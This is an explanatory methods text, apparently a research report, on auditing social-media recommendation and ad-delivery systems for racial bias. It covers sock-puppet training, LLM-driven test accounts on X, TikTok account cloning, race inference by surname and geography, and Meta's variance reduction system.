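A statistically significant difference can still be a weak signal of race for any one account. Suppose 13% of a platform's users are Black, and 20% of Black users but only 10% of others visit a certain site. A visitor to that site has a 23% chance of being Black. If five such sites each double the odds independently, someone who visits all five has an 83% chance of being Black. Real browsing habits overlap, so an auditor would probably need more than five sites to reach that figure.

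It is harder to check whether the platform has inferred the intended race. Papadogiannakis and colleagues built profiles by visiting selected websites, and expected advertising companies to infer each user's gender and interests from them. Google displays some of its inferences, and *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared the age and gender displayed for survey participants with the participants' own answers. An auditor can make the same comparison for test accounts. If Google lists accounts trained to appear female as female, the training works for gender, but it may not work for race.

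An auditor can also look for a harmless difference that the race signal should produce, such as more adverts for textured-hair products. The auditor must choose this check in advance and keep it separate from the outcome being studied. Otherwise, the same adverts would count both as proof that the signal worked and as evidence of bias. If the adverts do not appear, the platform may not have detected the signal, or it may have detected it without changing those adverts.

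### The 2020 housing audit

Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, used sock puppets to audit housing adverts and property sites. They trained each sock puppet's online profile to be associated with a race, a gender or a combination of the two, and described what other auditors would need to train and verify profiles for more groups. Combinations matter because an effect on Black women may not show up in an average over all Black profiles or all female profiles.

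The first of the team's two audits collected adverts on several websites to see whether the number of housing adverts depended on the profile's apparent race or gender. The second compared the order in which major property sites recommended homes. The dataset that Karahalios (2020) published for the team covers 7 December 2018 to 19 March 2019. For each advert, it gives the date and time, the page, the profile's training and, where the team could collect them, a title and image. The team used a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike, to find duplicate images before coding them by subject and targeting. For each visit to a property site, the team recorded the profile's training, the location searched, and the location, price and number of rooms of the top homes.

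Asplund and colleagues found that the number and type of housing adverts differed by the profile's race, and that property recommendations were biased by gender. The study is therefore not evidence that property sites ranked homes differently by race.

Recording the type of advert as well as the number is important, because more housing adverts are not necessarily better. For example, one group of profiles might see 30 adverts for rentals and 10 for homes to buy, while another sees 10 for rentals and 20 for homes to buy. The first group sees more housing adverts in total (40 compared with 30) but half as many for homes to buy.

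The order of recommendations also needs a second measure. Suppose two profiles receive the same five homes, one in the order A, B, C, D, E and the other in the order B, A, C, E, D. Five homes form ten pairs, and the order differs for two of them (A and B, D and E), or 20%. This percentage measures how much the lists differ, but not which profile benefits. If B and E are the cheaper homes in their pairs, the second profile receives cheaper homes earlier. Auditors can check for such patterns if they record each home's price and number of rooms.

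In a master's thesis with the same title, Asplund (2019) described the target as indirect discrimination, meaning a correlation between what a system shows and a user's protected characteristics, even if the system does not have or use data on them. This definition can apply to a company that holds no data on race, but a correlation does not identify what the system responded to. If the training gives "Black" and "white" profiles different histories, the profiles differ in interests and perhaps apparent income as well as race.

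### Changing the signal while the behaviour stays fixed

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues express this problem as a formula. Y is the outcome, such as the share of management jobs in a feed. S is the signal that the platform can see, and π is the account's behaviour policy. E means the average over many accounts. The effect of changing the signal from s₀ to s₁ is:

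E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

The policy π is the same on both sides, so the accounts differ only in the signal. Most audits estimate something else:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

Real users' behaviour changes along with the race signal because it is related to their age, race and other traits. The same is true of most sock puppets, because auditors usually create a "type" of user by scripting what it watches or follows. When browsing history is the race signal, the behaviour and the signal are the same thing, and no later calculation can separate them.

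An auditor can separate the effect of an account's name from the effect of its behaviour by combining each of two sets of names with each of two behaviour policies. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of management jobs in each feed.

| Behaviour policy | Black-sounding names | White-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| Watches channels popular with Black viewers | 12% | 14% |
| Watches channels popular with white viewers | 22% | 25% |

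A typical audit would compare the top left cell with the bottom right and report a gap of 13 points. Changing the names while holding behaviour fixed accounts for only 2 or 3 of those points. The other 10 or 11 come from what the accounts watch.

Accounts that follow the same policy can still take different actions. If the platform shows different videos to the "Black" and "white" accounts, the policy may lead one to like a news report and the other to skip a football clip. The platform then responds to those actions, and the gap between what the two accounts are shown may grow. The formula includes this growth in the signal's effect because the signal caused the initial difference.

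The fixed-behaviour comparison can also miss a racial harm. In the earlier example, Beth's viewing history alone determined which job she saw first, so changing her name would have made no difference and the formula would have given zero. The 13-point gap is closer to what users experience if the two behaviour policies resemble how real Black and white users behave. An auditor with all four cells can report both figures.

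Gender is easier to isolate than race on some platforms because they have a setting for it. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) compared simulated men and women on Google's advertising network. One advert for executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,816 times for the men and 311 times for the women. Without a setting for race, an auditor has to rely on names, photographs or places, which also have other associations.

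### The experiment on X

Morosini and colleagues tested their design on X between 5 and 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. They used census and survey data to write 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race, level of education and political outlook. They gave GPT-4o, a language model, one persona as its instructions, and it decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. They ran 80 accounts with the same instructions for each persona, or 1,120 in total, and recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

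The researchers then varied the profile information available to X. For each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a different gender. They signalled age with the date of birth, gender with the display name and location with the IP address. Profile pictures showed landscapes or other non-human subjects.

The instructions guiding each account's behaviour included race, but the team did not vary it as a signal, so the experiment cannot show whether X responds to a user's apparent race. Comparing the Black personas with the white ones would not show this either, because they also differ in politics, age and education.

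For each account, the team measured how much more common six types of content were in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. The types included toxic, polarising and political posts. Averaged over all personas, the three signals made little difference. Of the 18 effects (three signals times six types), two were statistically significant. Accounts that appeared older received 0.8 percentage points more toxic content from the algorithm, and those in more urban states received 1.6 points less polarising content. Neither effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

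The results were less uniform for individual personas, as the same change seemed to increase a type of content for some and reduce it for others. Of the 252 effects tested across 14 personas, 26 were significant, about twice the 12.6 expected by chance. For all six types of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because each persona had only 20 accounts per condition. All the accounts were also new, and X may give profile details more weight when it has little history to use.

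Using the difference between the algorithmic and chronological feeds as the outcome may also have hidden some effects. Before the experiment, each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, which could have depended on the signals. Suppose a signal raises toxic posts from 4% to 6% in the chronological feed and from 5% to 7% in the algorithmic one. The user sees more toxic content in both, but the difference between the feeds remains one percentage point. An audit of race should therefore report each feed separately as well as the difference, or give all accounts the same list of people to follow.

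To adapt the design to race, an auditor could keep each persona's instructions unchanged and give half its accounts Black-sounding names and half white-sounding ones, with several names in each half. The average effect could still hide differences in treatment, because it would be zero if a Black-sounding name reduced management jobs by 4 points for one persona and increased them by 4 for another. The auditor should decide in advance which personas to compare, since comparing all of them will probably produce some differences by chance.

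The language model may also follow a stereotype when told to act as a Black user. The team argues that any such bias cancels out if it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. But if the platform responds to names differently depending on what a user likes, a stereotyped persona could produce misleading results about real Black users. Basing the account's behaviour on volunteers' viewing records would reduce that risk.

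### Can an auditor change only race?

These designs assume that an auditor can change an account's race while keeping everything else the same. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues describe a problem called a failure of information equivalence, in which a cue meant to change beliefs about one attribute also changes beliefs about others. If accounts named DaShawn see fewer management jobs than accounts named Connor, the platform may have responded to class rather than race.

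Even with better names, an audit can leave out much of how race affects people's lives. In the United States, race influences where people live, what they earn and whom they know. If an auditor gives a "Black" and a "white" account the same address, income, school and viewing history, the accounts may differ only by a name or a face. Real pairs of users this similar may also be rare.

Auditors can reasonably reply that they only need to change a signal the platform can see, not anyone's race. An experiment can test whether using one set of names instead of another causes accounts to receive fewer job adverts, without a theory of what race is. A class explanation would not make the result harmless. If software shows Lakisha fewer good jobs because it associates her name with poverty, she still loses opportunities because of a name that signals her race.

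This reply justifies a claim about the names, but not the claim that race had an effect independent of class. To test that, the auditor has to vary class as well. In *Do Landlords Discriminate in the Rental Housing Market?*, Hanson and Hawley emailed landlords in ten US cities under names associated with Black or white people, and varied the wording to suggest a higher or lower social class. Landlords replied less often to the Black names overall. In the comparisons by class, Hanson and Hawley found discrimination when both emails used the "low-class" wording. The effect of a racial cue can therefore depend on the class cue beside it, and an audit that tests only one class may miss it.

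An auditor can similarly give both "Black" and "white" names to test accounts with working-class and middle-class job titles. Repeating the test with photographs would also help, because names and faces have different associations. If names and photographs both produce a similar gap at each class level, the class associations of particular names are a less likely explanation. If only the names produce a gap, the platform may be responding to those associations, or it may not be analysing the photographs.

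## Training and running the test accounts

A new account may have a name and a photograph, but it has almost no history for a recommender to use. After creating a sock puppet account, auditors therefore train it on chosen content, check that its recommendations have moved towards the intended profile, and then collect the recommendations they want to study. Most of the studies in this section trained accounts on interests such as politics or cooking, not race, but an audit for racial bias would use the same steps.

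### Creating and training an account

Platforms make it difficult to open accounts in bulk. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, used each new TikTok account by hand for two to four days, until adverts appeared, which they took as a sign that TikTok considered the user real. They then reset the feed and the phone's identifiers so the warm-up would not affect the experiment. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its accounts residential US internet addresses with matching time zones and languages, after testing the settings on bot detectors. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each puppet only once to avoid carry-over, the influence of earlier activity on later results.

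Training can fail if the account only watches videos. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts passively watched many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but their feeds did not become meaningfully political. The researchers then had each account search for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each. This worked for most accounts after three days, or 150 videos. Yan and Wu credit the searches, which signal an interest more clearly than watching does. But the new method also used videos from prominent channels instead of a random sample, so the choice of channels may have contributed.

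Accounts are easier to train on some interests than others. Le and colleagues had each account go through at least 100 videos, liking every video of a chosen kind and skipping the rest, and continue until it had liked four of the last ten. An account trained on pets then received about three times as many pet videos as an untrained one. An account trained to like sad videos on any subject received no more sad videos than the untrained one. With one account per condition, this is only a hint, but a recommender may similarly respond readily to an interest in textured-hair care and much less to a preference for Black creators across many subjects.

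The auditor also has to decide when to stop training each account. A fixed number of videos gives every account the same amount of training, but some may end up more personalised than others. A rule such as "four of the last ten" makes personalisation more even but lets the amount of training vary. If "Black" accounts need 150 videos to meet it and "white" accounts need 100, the groups differ in history length as well as race.

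### Checking that the training worked

Yan and Wu checked their 20 trained accounts before using them. They collected about 60 recommended videos per account and labelled each video as left-leaning, right-leaning, neutral or non-political. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them matched its intended leaning than the opposite one. Accounts that failed got up to two more days of training. Seventeen accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, the left-leaning accounts received 45% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning videos, and the right-leaning accounts received 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning videos.

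The averages are more convincing than the rule. An account with 8 left-leaning, 7 right-leaning and 7 neutral political videos out of 60 would also have counted as left-leaning. A stricter rule would require a minimum gap between the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

Dropping the accounts that fail validation can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose 14 of 20 "Black" accounts pass and see 10 percentage points fewer management jobs than "white" accounts, while the other six see no gap. The average gap across all 20 is 7 points. An auditor should report both figures, because the 10-point gap describes users whom the platform treats as Black, and the 7-point gap describes the average effect of the training.

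Yan and Wu then compared the comments that TikTok showed the 17 accounts and five untrained ones under 65 politically neutral election videos. All the accounts saw nearly the same top comments, but for more than a quarter of the videos, the order differed noticeably more between groups than within them. The researchers could examine only five videos, all from one channel, to see whether TikTok moved agreeable comments upwards, and the results were mixed. An audit for racial bias should also record the order of comments, because two viewers of a Black creator's video might get the same 50 comments, with a racist one at the top for only one of them.

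### Collecting recommendations without more training

Scrolling through a feed to record it also changes which videos appear next. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this by using a request inside the TikTok app that returns upcoming videos without reporting whether anyone watched them. Yan and Wu similarly read the list of recommended videos on TikTok's website and closed the session before any played. Le and colleagues instead scrolled past 50 videos after training, which could register as a loss of interest. However, fetching a list captures the feed at only one moment, whereas a real user's reactions would change what came next.

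Whether an audit uses the website or the app may also matter. About two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and Kaplan and colleagues, who ran the app on simulated Android phones, knew of no evidence that the website recommends the same videos. An audit of the website, such as Yan and Wu's, may not reflect what most users see.

A platform also recommends content in several places. *Empire Amplifier* recorded YouTube's homepage, search results, autoplay videos and sidebar separately. The sidebar accompanies a particular video, so it probably depends less on the account's history than the homepage does. An auditor who pools data from the two could miss a racial difference that appears only on the homepage.

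### Which choices changed the results on YouTube

Earlier audits, which used different accounts, starting videos and watch times, had reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's political leaning. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested how much such choices matter. They trained each puppet on 32 videos, either mainstream ones averaging 5.9 million views or fringe ones averaging 25,000. The puppet then opened a starting video and followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next for ten levels. They ran puppets with different settings at the same time and compared the recommended videos' popularity, topics and variety of channels.

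The table gives the results for popularity. Each figure is the difference in average views between two settings, minus the difference between puppets with identical settings. An interval that includes zero means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Choice | Effect on average views (millions) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos, with a mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
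| Training videos, with a fringe seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed, after mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after fringe training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Logged-in account or browser cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| History kept or cleared | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each training video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
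| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
| Clicking a video or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| First or tenth level of recommendations | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |

Changing one seed video generally had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos. Suppose an auditor trains some accounts on Black creators and others on white creators, then opens the same pop song on all of them. The song could largely determine the next recommendations and hide a difference produced by the training. Using many seeds and reporting the results for each would reduce this risk, and so would examining the homepage. Recommended videos also became less popular and less varied at deeper levels, so the level examined matters.

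Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors can save money by using browsers with cookies instead of accounts, playing only 10% of each training video and loading addresses instead of simulating clicks. If the 32 videos last half an hour each, playing 10% cuts training from 16 hours to about an hour and a half. The accounts cost $8 a month each.

The evidence for these savings is weaker than that about seeds. Each comparison of accounts, clicks or watch times used about four sets of recommendations per setting. The interval for watching 50% or 25% of each video is so wide that the true effect could exceed that of changing the training videos. The researchers also never compared 100% with 10% directly, and Google's papers list watch time among the inputs to YouTube's ranking. One possible explanation is that YouTube counts a view after about 30 seconds, which is less than 10% of a ten-minute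 video. On TikTok, watching 10% of a 20-second video takes two seconds, which Kaplan and colleagues used as the upper limit for a skip.

Cookies are also unsuitable for audits that signal race through a profile name or photograph, because a browser that is not logged in has neither. Clearing an account's history changed its recommendations, so auditors may be able to reuse accounts. But the researchers did not compare cleared accounts with new ones, and a race signal from an earlier run might persist. Using a new account for each run is safer until someone tests this.

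### Copying an account's history

Puppets that follow the same rules can still end up with different histories, so Kaplan and colleagues developed a method for TikTok that they call cloning. They first recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched and skipped. They then edited these messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them to TikTok. The new account acquired the same viewing history without playing any videos.

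To test the method, they trained an account to watch cooking videos and cloned it four times. They then fetched the next 200 videos for the original, the clones and three untrained accounts. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than the untrained accounts. The clones' feeds were not identical, since TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

The researchers used clones to find out how users can get rid of a topic. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of recommendations for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. When some clones later started watching the topic again, it rebounded in 11 of 15 runs for those that had skipped it and in 5 of 15 for those that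 had used "Not Interested".

An auditor could improve Marc Faddoul's test of TikTok's suggested accounts by cloning one account 20 times. Ten clones would follow a Black comedian, ten would follow a white comedian with a similar audience, and the auditor would compare the suggestions. All 20 would have the same history, so earlier activity could not explain a difference. To test names, the auditor could give half the new accounts Black-sounding names and half white-sounding names before copying the history. A few unchanged clones would show how much the feeds vary by chance.

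Cloning copies what an account watched in its feed but not its searches, so the clones in the main experiment lacked the search and 25 videos that began the original's training. This does not bias comparisons between clones, but they may be less personalised than the original. Cloning also requires researchers to bypass the app's security, and an app update could stop the method from working.

### Ten teenagers and 5,500 videos

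For *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026), ISD analysts created ten TikTok profiles in September 2025 that posed as British 15-year-olds. Two had a neutral interest in the Israel-Palestine conflict, two were left-wing, two were right-wing, one followed male lifestyle influencers, one was far-right and two were controls. They trained each profile by hand in six 15-minute sessions, searching for set terms and watching relevant videos to the end. A bot then ran each account for 15 minutes at a time over 14 days. It watched a video for at least a minute if the description resembled the profile's keywords, and otherwise swiped on. This produced a dataset of over 5,500 videos.

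The profile interested in male lifestyle influencers had searched for terms such as "alpha male" and "high value man". By its sixth session, it had received four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust. One left-wing profile, whose search terms included "refugee support", received videos about a Jewish or Zionist lobby. One account is enough to show that TikTok recommended such videos within an hour and a half to a user registered as 15.

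One account is not enough to estimate how often similar profiles would receive antisemitic videos. If the only profile of its kind receives them, the 95% interval for the share of similar profiles that would also receive them runs from 2.5% to 100%. Collecting thousands more videos from the same account would not narrow that interval. ISD also reports that antisemitic videos reached some interest groups faster than others, and that users uninterested in politics were much less likely to see them. These comparisons are weak because ISD used only one or two profiles per interest and did not publish a count of antisemitic videos for each.

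The training may also have contributed to the result. The far-right profile had searched for "jewish lobby" and "rothschilds", so its feed is weak evidence of what TikTok recommends unprompted. For every profile, analysts chose the bot's keywords from common phrases in the videos that profile had already received. If TikTok recommended videos about the conflict early on, the bot might have sought out more of them. The theme counts in *Amplifying Antisemitism* add up to 6,817 videos, perhaps because they include the manual sessions or count some videos twice.

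A follow-up could use 20 profiles per interest and set the keywords before training. If 12 of 20 left-wing profiles and 4 of 20 controls then received antisemitic videos, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. This would still only test what TikTok shows about Jewish people. To find out whether TikTok treats Jewish users differently, the auditor would have to vary whether the profiles appear to belong to Jewish users.

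### Scripts, language models or people

A puppet's choices can come from a script, a language model or a person.

| Who decides | Realism | Main cost | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Low; keywords miss irony and coded language | Writing and maintaining the software | High if the timing is regular |
| Language model | Higher; it can respond to the meaning of a post, but may act out a stereotype | The same software, plus a charge for each decision | Similar to a script, because software still controls the browser or app |
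| Person | Highest, though researchers are still playing a role | Working time, and exposure to abuse | Lower, but many accounts on one device may look suspicious |

ISD trained its accounts manually, which took 90 minutes per profile, or 15 hours for ten accounts. A hundred accounts would take 150 hours, and people may apply the same instructions differently. Software is more consistent but still takes time. Le and colleagues needed about eight hours to process 1,000 videos at 30 seconds each, and TikTok's bot detection sometimes interrupted them.

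Using a language model to control a test account can improve its decisions without making its browsing more reliable. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested software agents on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agents were good at recognising several manipulative designs, but unstable browsing and security barriers kept them from finishing some tasks. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* explains that even the language-model accounts on X needed an instruction to act on at least one post in five.

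For most audits of race, it makes sense for people to write the viewing rules and check a sample of decisions, a language model to apply the rules to each video, and a script to carry out the actions with irregular pauses. The auditor should record every lock and suspension by group. If the platform suspends 30% of the "Black" accounts and 10% of the "white" ones, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable, and the difference in suspensions may itself be a sign of bias. A platform may also serve suspected bots different content without blocking them, which can make it harder for the auditor to notice that accounts have been detected.

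### Effects on other users and the law

Test accounts can affect real people. A like or a follow may help a video spread, and an account that skips every Black creator may reduce those creators' exposure. Yan and Wu avoided likes, follows and comments for this reason and deleted the test accounts afterwards, though they accept that relying on weaker signals may have led them to underestimate personalisation. Kaplan and colleagues also avoided all three, but "Not Interested" might still count against a creator. An auditor can limit the harm by using few accounts, spreading actions over many creators and favouring large channels, where one more view or skip matters less.

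Fake accounts and automated collection often breach a platform's terms of service. In the United States, Christian Sandvig and other researchers went to court because they feared that such work could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that breaching a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law, and dismissed the case as moot. The paper on the X experiment describes the litigation as allowing researchers to violate terms of service, which overstates the ruling. The decision does not bind other courts, and a company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

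In the European Union, researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms and search engines under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Their research must concern systemic risks, which include discrimination. Detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. A separate provision covers public data, but neither provision gives researchers a general right to create fake accounts. A platform that does not record race cannot supply a breakdown by race, but researchers could request recommendations by district and compare areas with different racial makeups, then use test accounts to investigate the cause of any gap.

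## Measuring the race of the people recommended

Auditors choose which race a test account signals, but the creators, friends and advert audiences on a platform are real people, and the platform seldom records their race. To find out whether Black creators get less exposure than white ones, an auditor first has to label the creators by race, and mistakes in the labels change the result.

### Where the labels come from

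| Source | How the auditor gets a label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People state their own race | Outsiders rarely have access to it |
| Voter file | A public register lists each voter's race | Only a few US states record it |
| Name and address | Software estimates race from both | Many errors, which differ by group |
| Census data for an area | The auditor compares places with different racial make-ups | Identifies no individual's race |
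| Photograph | Raters judge a person's race or skin tone | Captures appearance, not identity |

Self-reported race is the usual standard for checking the other methods. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* reports that Meta and LinkedIn have asked users to volunteer their race for internal fairness checks, but outside auditors cannot use the answers. Voter files are the nearest substitute. Figures in *ℓBISG* (2026) imply that about 3% of voters in Florida's file and 9% in North Carolina's have no race recorded. The files also omit people who never registered.

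Elsewhere, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, the odds are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the person has a 67% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The surname figures come from US census files. Those released in April 2026 cover about 90% of the population, but *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that precision dropped sharply for voters whose names were not in them.

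Photographs work well for auditing how viewers react to a creator's appearance. Airbnb, for instance, has people label its users' perceived race from names and photos. An auditor can avoid guessing at race by using a skin tone scale, as Gleason and colleagues did for image search. However, skin tone varies widely within racial groups, so an auditor cannot convert average skin tone into an exposure ratio for Black creators.

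Dropping people without a label can also bias an audit. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied Google adverts for a US state agency and included users whose gender Google had not inferred. They note that such users are more likely to have a small online footprint, which correlates with low socioeconomic status.

### How labelling errors shrink a gap

Suppose a platform recommends 50% of white creators and 40% of Black creators to new users. An auditor's labels are correct for 80% of the people labelled white and 80% of those labelled Black, and the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets recommended. The auditor will measure these rates:

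- Labelled white: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%
- Labelled Black: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

The 10-point gap appears as 6 points. With two groups, the rule is:

measured gap = true gap × (share of people labelled white who are white − share of people labelled Black who are white)

The term in brackets is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an auditor who knows how accurate the labels are can divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the 10 points. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.6, so the auditor needs about 1 ÷ 0.6² = 2.8 times as many people to detect the gap as reliably as with perfect labels.

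### How errors can create or reverse a gap

The rule fails if the mistakes are related to the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 Black and 1,000 white creators. In each group, half have a professional photograph and half have a dim one. The platform recommends 50% of those with professional photographs and 30% of those with dim ones, regardless of race, so the true rate is 40% for both groups. The raters label everyone correctly except for 250 white creators with dim photographs, whom they label Black.

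| | People | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 1,250 | 475 | 38% |
| Labelled white | 750 | 325 | 43% |

The auditor would report a gap of about 5 points that does not exist. If the platform instead recommended Black creators 2 points more often than white creators with the same kind of photograph, the labelled Black rate would rise only to 39.6%, and the auditor would still report a disadvantage of almost 4 points for Black creators.

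Inferring race from names also produces systematic errors. For example, it may label an Asian woman "white" if she takes a white husband's surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) found that such errors biased estimates of voting behaviour among Asian and Hispanic women, especially where the group was small. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann also cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities, but could still help identify their direction.

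An auditor can check for this problem by asking a sample of creators for their race, then comparing the error rates for creators the platform recommends often with the rates for those it recommends rarely. If the rates differ within a racial group, dividing by a single number won't correct the gap.

### An audit of college adverts

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used North Carolina's voter file to avoid inferring race. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people an advert reaches, but it does report their location. For each test, the team uploaded a list of 15,000 Black voters from one group of areas, such as Raleigh, and 15,000 white voters from another, such as Charlotte. If the advert appeared in Raleigh, they could conclude that a Black voter had seen it. They then repeated the test with the areas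 swapped, so that location could not explain the result.

The team ran the adverts in pairs, one promoting a for-profit college and the other a public college whose students were less likely to be Black. Both adverts targeted the same audience and had the same budget and running time. A single advert might be shown to a group that is 60% Black because fewer white people are online that day, but this would affect both adverts in a pair. The team therefore measured the difference between the two adverts in the share of viewers who were Black.

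When the adverts used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's audience had a larger share of Black people in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The team then used pictures from the colleges' real adverts, showing a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one. With these pictures, the difference was significant for all three pairs of colleges, and for one pair it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points. Further tests used colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's advert was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University's.

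The researchers attribute these differences to Meta's delivery software. The paired design rules out explanations such as differences in who was online. However, the adverts ran for 24 hours with the goal of increasing website traffic, so the software may have responded partly to early clicks. Ali and colleagues' nearly invisible pictures, described earlier, are better evidence that Meta's software can skew delivery before users react.

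### When auditors have to infer race

Few states have voter files like North Carolina's, so Imana and colleagues tested whether paired adverts would still work with BISG. They applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled people Black or white if the estimated probability of that race exceeded 50%. Only 49.8% of those labelled Black were Black, while 14.4% of those labelled white were Black. An audience the auditor believed was half Black would therefore have been about one-third Black.

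The team then simulated two adverts aimed at 30,000 people. The platform showed the first 13% less often to Black people and 13% more often to everyone else, but showed the second equally often to everyone.

| | Auditor knows true race | Auditor infers race |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of first advert's audience | 43% | 48% |
| Black share of second advert's audience | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 7 points | 2 points |
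| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.07 | 1.39 |

The gap shrinks to about a third of its true size, roughly as the earlier rule predicts (0.498 − 0.144 = 0.354), and is no longer significant. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, labelling errors always shrink a real gap and never create one. One assumption is that the platform treats people of the same race alike, whether their labels are right or wrong. That is doubtful if the platform responds to neighbourhood, because BISG also uses neighbourhood to assign labels. The labels may then match the platform's treatment more closely than true race does, and the measured gap could exceed the true one.

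To correct the gap, the auditor solves two equations. In the simulation, the first advert reached 976 of the 15,000 people labelled Black (6.51%) and 1,065 of the 15,000 labelled white (7.10%). If b is the true rate for Black people and w the rate for everyone else:

- 0.498b + 0.502w = 6.51%
- 0.144b + 0.856w = 7.10%

The solution is b = 5.7% and w = 7.3%, which matches the rates the team put into the simulation. Imana and colleagues use these rates to estimate how many Black and white people saw each advert, and then test the difference again. In this example, the difference becomes statistically significant, with a test statistic of 3.73.

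The corrected size of the gap is useful, but the new significance test understates the uncertainty. It treats the estimated numbers of Black and white viewers as if Meta had reported them, although the correction magnifies random variation along with the gap. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they included no random variation in delivery. An auditor should report the corrected gap with a wider margin of error and collect more data. In the team's simulations, doubling the audience to 60,000 was enough to detect this gap without correction.

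A stricter threshold also reduces mislabelling. When the team labelled people only if the probability exceeded 70%, the share of white people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%. But this threshold excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive, so the result may not apply to them. Always choosing the most likely race led a commercial supplier of voter data to undercount Black voters in North Carolina by 28.2 percentage points, according to an abstract listed with the US government's record of *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*.

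### How Meta uses inferred race

Meta itself relies on BISG to measure how its adverts reach different racial groups. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids to bring the audience for a housing advert closer to the make-up of the eligible users. Meta later extended it to job and credit adverts. For each advert, the company adds up the differences between the two audiences and halves the total:

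| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience (invented) | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Actual audience (invented) | 12% | 18% | 60% | 10% |
| Difference | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The variance here is 20 ÷ 2 = 10%. The settlement requires 81% of housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times to have a variance by estimated race of no more than 10%. If labelling errors shrink the measured differences, some adverts could meet this limit even though their true variance exceeds it.

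Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same adverts with and without the system. The system reduced variance, but each advert reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement's metric is based on how often an advert appears, not how many people see it, so Meta could balance the numbers by showing the advert repeatedly to the same Black users. An auditor should report both the racial balance of an audience and the number of people reached in each group.

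### Twitter's county audit

Twitter had no racial data on its users, so its researchers compared counties. Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, assigned tens of millions of US users to the county where they logged in most often. They counted how many times the personalised timeline showed each user's tweets to different readers between 1 and 9 September 2021, and adjusted for followers and activity:

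normalised impressions = unique impressions ÷ [(1 + tweets) × (1 + followers)]

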